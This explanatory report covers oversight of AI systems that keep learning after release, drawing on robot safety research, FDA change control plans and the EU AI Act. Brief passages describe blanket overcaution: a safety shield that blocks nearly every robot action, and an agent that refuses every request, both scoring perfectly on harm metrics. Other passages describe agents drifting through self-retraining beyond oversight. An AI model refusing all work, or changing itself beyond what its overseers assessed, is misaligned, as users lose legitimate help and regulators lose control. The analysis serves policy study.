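A bad update to a humanoid robot could injure someone before anyone could roll it back. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes several safeguards. An update would have to stay within a set of permitted changes and pass a check by a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the changed robot would do. People would oversee the whole process.

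Their survey arranges existing safety methods in five layers and finds two large gaps. No system explicitly enforces a rule that the robot must never lose a safety-critical skill. Current safeguards also largely don't account for changes to the robot's body, although a worn joint or a new gripper can make a previously safe movement dangerous. The framework is an untested proposal. Its simulator could also be wrong about situations the robot hasn't met, where checks matter most.

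Qin and colleagues built one such layer, a shield that screened each action just before their simulated robots carried it out. On five of six tasks, it removed 98 to 100 per cent of safety violations, but it did this by discarding nearly every action, because the researchers had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace. The robots completed no tasks with the shield on. Without it, they had succeeded on only one of the six tasks, and only 2 per cent of the time.

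The original evaluation had missed this because it counted violations but not completed tasks. An update check for a language model can have the same flaw. An agent that refuses every request has a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests, so the company has to test harmless ones too.

### Approving medical updates in advance

Regulators of medical devices have faced a similar problem for years. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with new data, this could mean a review for every important update.

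In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies for permission to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

The FDA's final guidance on AI devices, published in December 2024, divides a manufacturer's plan for changing a device into three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, and it allows devices to adapt to one hospital or patient. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

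Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan for updating the software might allow retraining on images from new scanner models, as long as the software still finds at least 92 per cent of strokes in a separate set of test scans. If an updated version finds only 91 per cent, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to look for tumours too, it needs a new review, however well the updated version performs.

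The 92 per cent in this example is a fixed minimum, so 40 small losses could not add up to a result below it. A plan that compared each version only with the previous one would not prevent this. The law also sets a fixed reference point for rival products. Many manufacturers gain permission to sell a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the existing device has been changed under a plan, they may compare theirs only with the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, so a series of small updates can't gradually lower the standard for the next company.

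This approach works best when developers know which changes they want and can measure the result. A stroke detector, for example, has a narrow task and can be tested on scans with known diagnoses. Developers of an office agent that learns from whatever its users ask could not list its future changes in the same way, and a plan that allowed it to "become more helpful" would limit almost nothing.

### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

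Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act also covers systems that change after release, defining an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan.

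Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation, which must describe them in detail and explain how the system will stay compliant. This resembles the American plan, although the Act sets no numerical limit on drift.

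A provider could document weekly retraining in which each update may lose half a point on some safety measure. Every update would match the description, but together the losses could make the system unsafe. Although the provider would still have to keep the system compliant, a limit on the total loss since the assessed version would reveal the problem much sooner.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence what the system later takes in. For example, a hiring system might learn from the careers of people who were hired, all of whom it had ranked highly. It would then receive no evidence about the good candidates it had rejected.

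Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, override its decisions and stop it safely. If the system keeps learning, they would need up-to-date information about how it has changed.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026, and the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postpones the main rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

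| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 3, definitions | Applies |
| Article 50, telling people when they are dealing with AI | Has applied since 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for providers of general-purpose models | Apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 15, oversight and feedback loops | Apply from 2 December 2027 to most stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2028 to those built into regulated products |
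| Article 43(4), new assessments | Has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are largely cosmetic and have only given the EU more time. That time could be useful for systems that learn if regulators use it to work out how precisely a provider must describe future changes and whether to count small changes together.

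### General-purpose agents and laboratories

Neither system of rules fits general-purpose agents well. The FDA regulates software intended for medical purposes, so the invoice agent is outside its authority. In the EU, the high-risk duties depend mainly on what a system is for, and paying suppliers is probably not a high-risk use. If so, the agent could rewrite its own rules every night without needing a new assessment under Article 43(4).

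That would change if the company started using the agent to choose between job applicants. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a business takes on the duties of a provider if it puts someone else's system to a high-risk use. The same applies to a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system. It is less clear who has modified a system that changed through its users' ordinary work.

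*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the example of a developer that trains a model not to discriminate and another company that adapts it for insurance. An insurance agent then uses the model for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent's work caused the change, but the developer understands the technology far better, and the company that adapted the model chose to sell it to insurers. Today the companies that understand models best also control how they behave. If models learn during use, some of that control would pass to people with much less expertise.

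The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Wilf-Townsend points out that such thresholds become less reliable if models gain abilities after release. Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. Months of learning from one office's work would use far less than that, even if the learning removed most of the model's refusals.

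Goemans and colleagues recommend monitoring models after release and adding rules for AI companies, agents and cloud services, though how well monitoring works will depend on how the models learn. If every customer's agent learns differently, regulators may want to examine each one to monitor them, and Wilf-Townsend warns that this could expose a great deal about the people who use them.

These rules apply even less to systems that stay inside a laboratory. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Its preamble also indicates that the duties for general-purpose models should not cover purely internal use that isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company could therefore let an agent retrain itself on research computers for months with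 little outside scrutiny under the Act. If a supposedly sealed test reaches a real organisation by accident, as happened in 2026, it is hard to classify as either excluded testing or testing in real-world conditions.

### When approval delays a repair

Rules that slow down dangerous updates can also slow down repairs. Suppose a high-risk hiring system has learned to reject qualified applicants over 50 and wrongly rejects five of them a day. Its developers correct the fault in two days, but the correction counts as a substantial modification and needs a new assessment, which takes six weeks. If the system keeps running unchanged during the assessment, it will wrongly reject another 210 people.

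Under the AI Act, a provider that finds a high-risk system breaking the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The provider could switch off the ranking function or return to the version that passed the original assessment. Providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, so the assessment may take much less than six weeks. Delay is a greater problem when the old version also has a serious flaw, or when people depend on the service and have no substitute.

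Providers could reduce the delay by including emergency repairs in their plans from the start. The FDA generally allows manufacturers to install routine cybersecurity patches without a new review. A plan for a learning agent could similarly permit immediate changes that only remove a tool, lower a spending limit or require approval for more actions, provided that full tests follow within days. Repairs that retrain the model would need testing first, because training meant to fix one fault can create another. Even a tighter limit can do harm. If a hospital's scheduling agent lost permission to move appointments, patients could miss urgent treatment.
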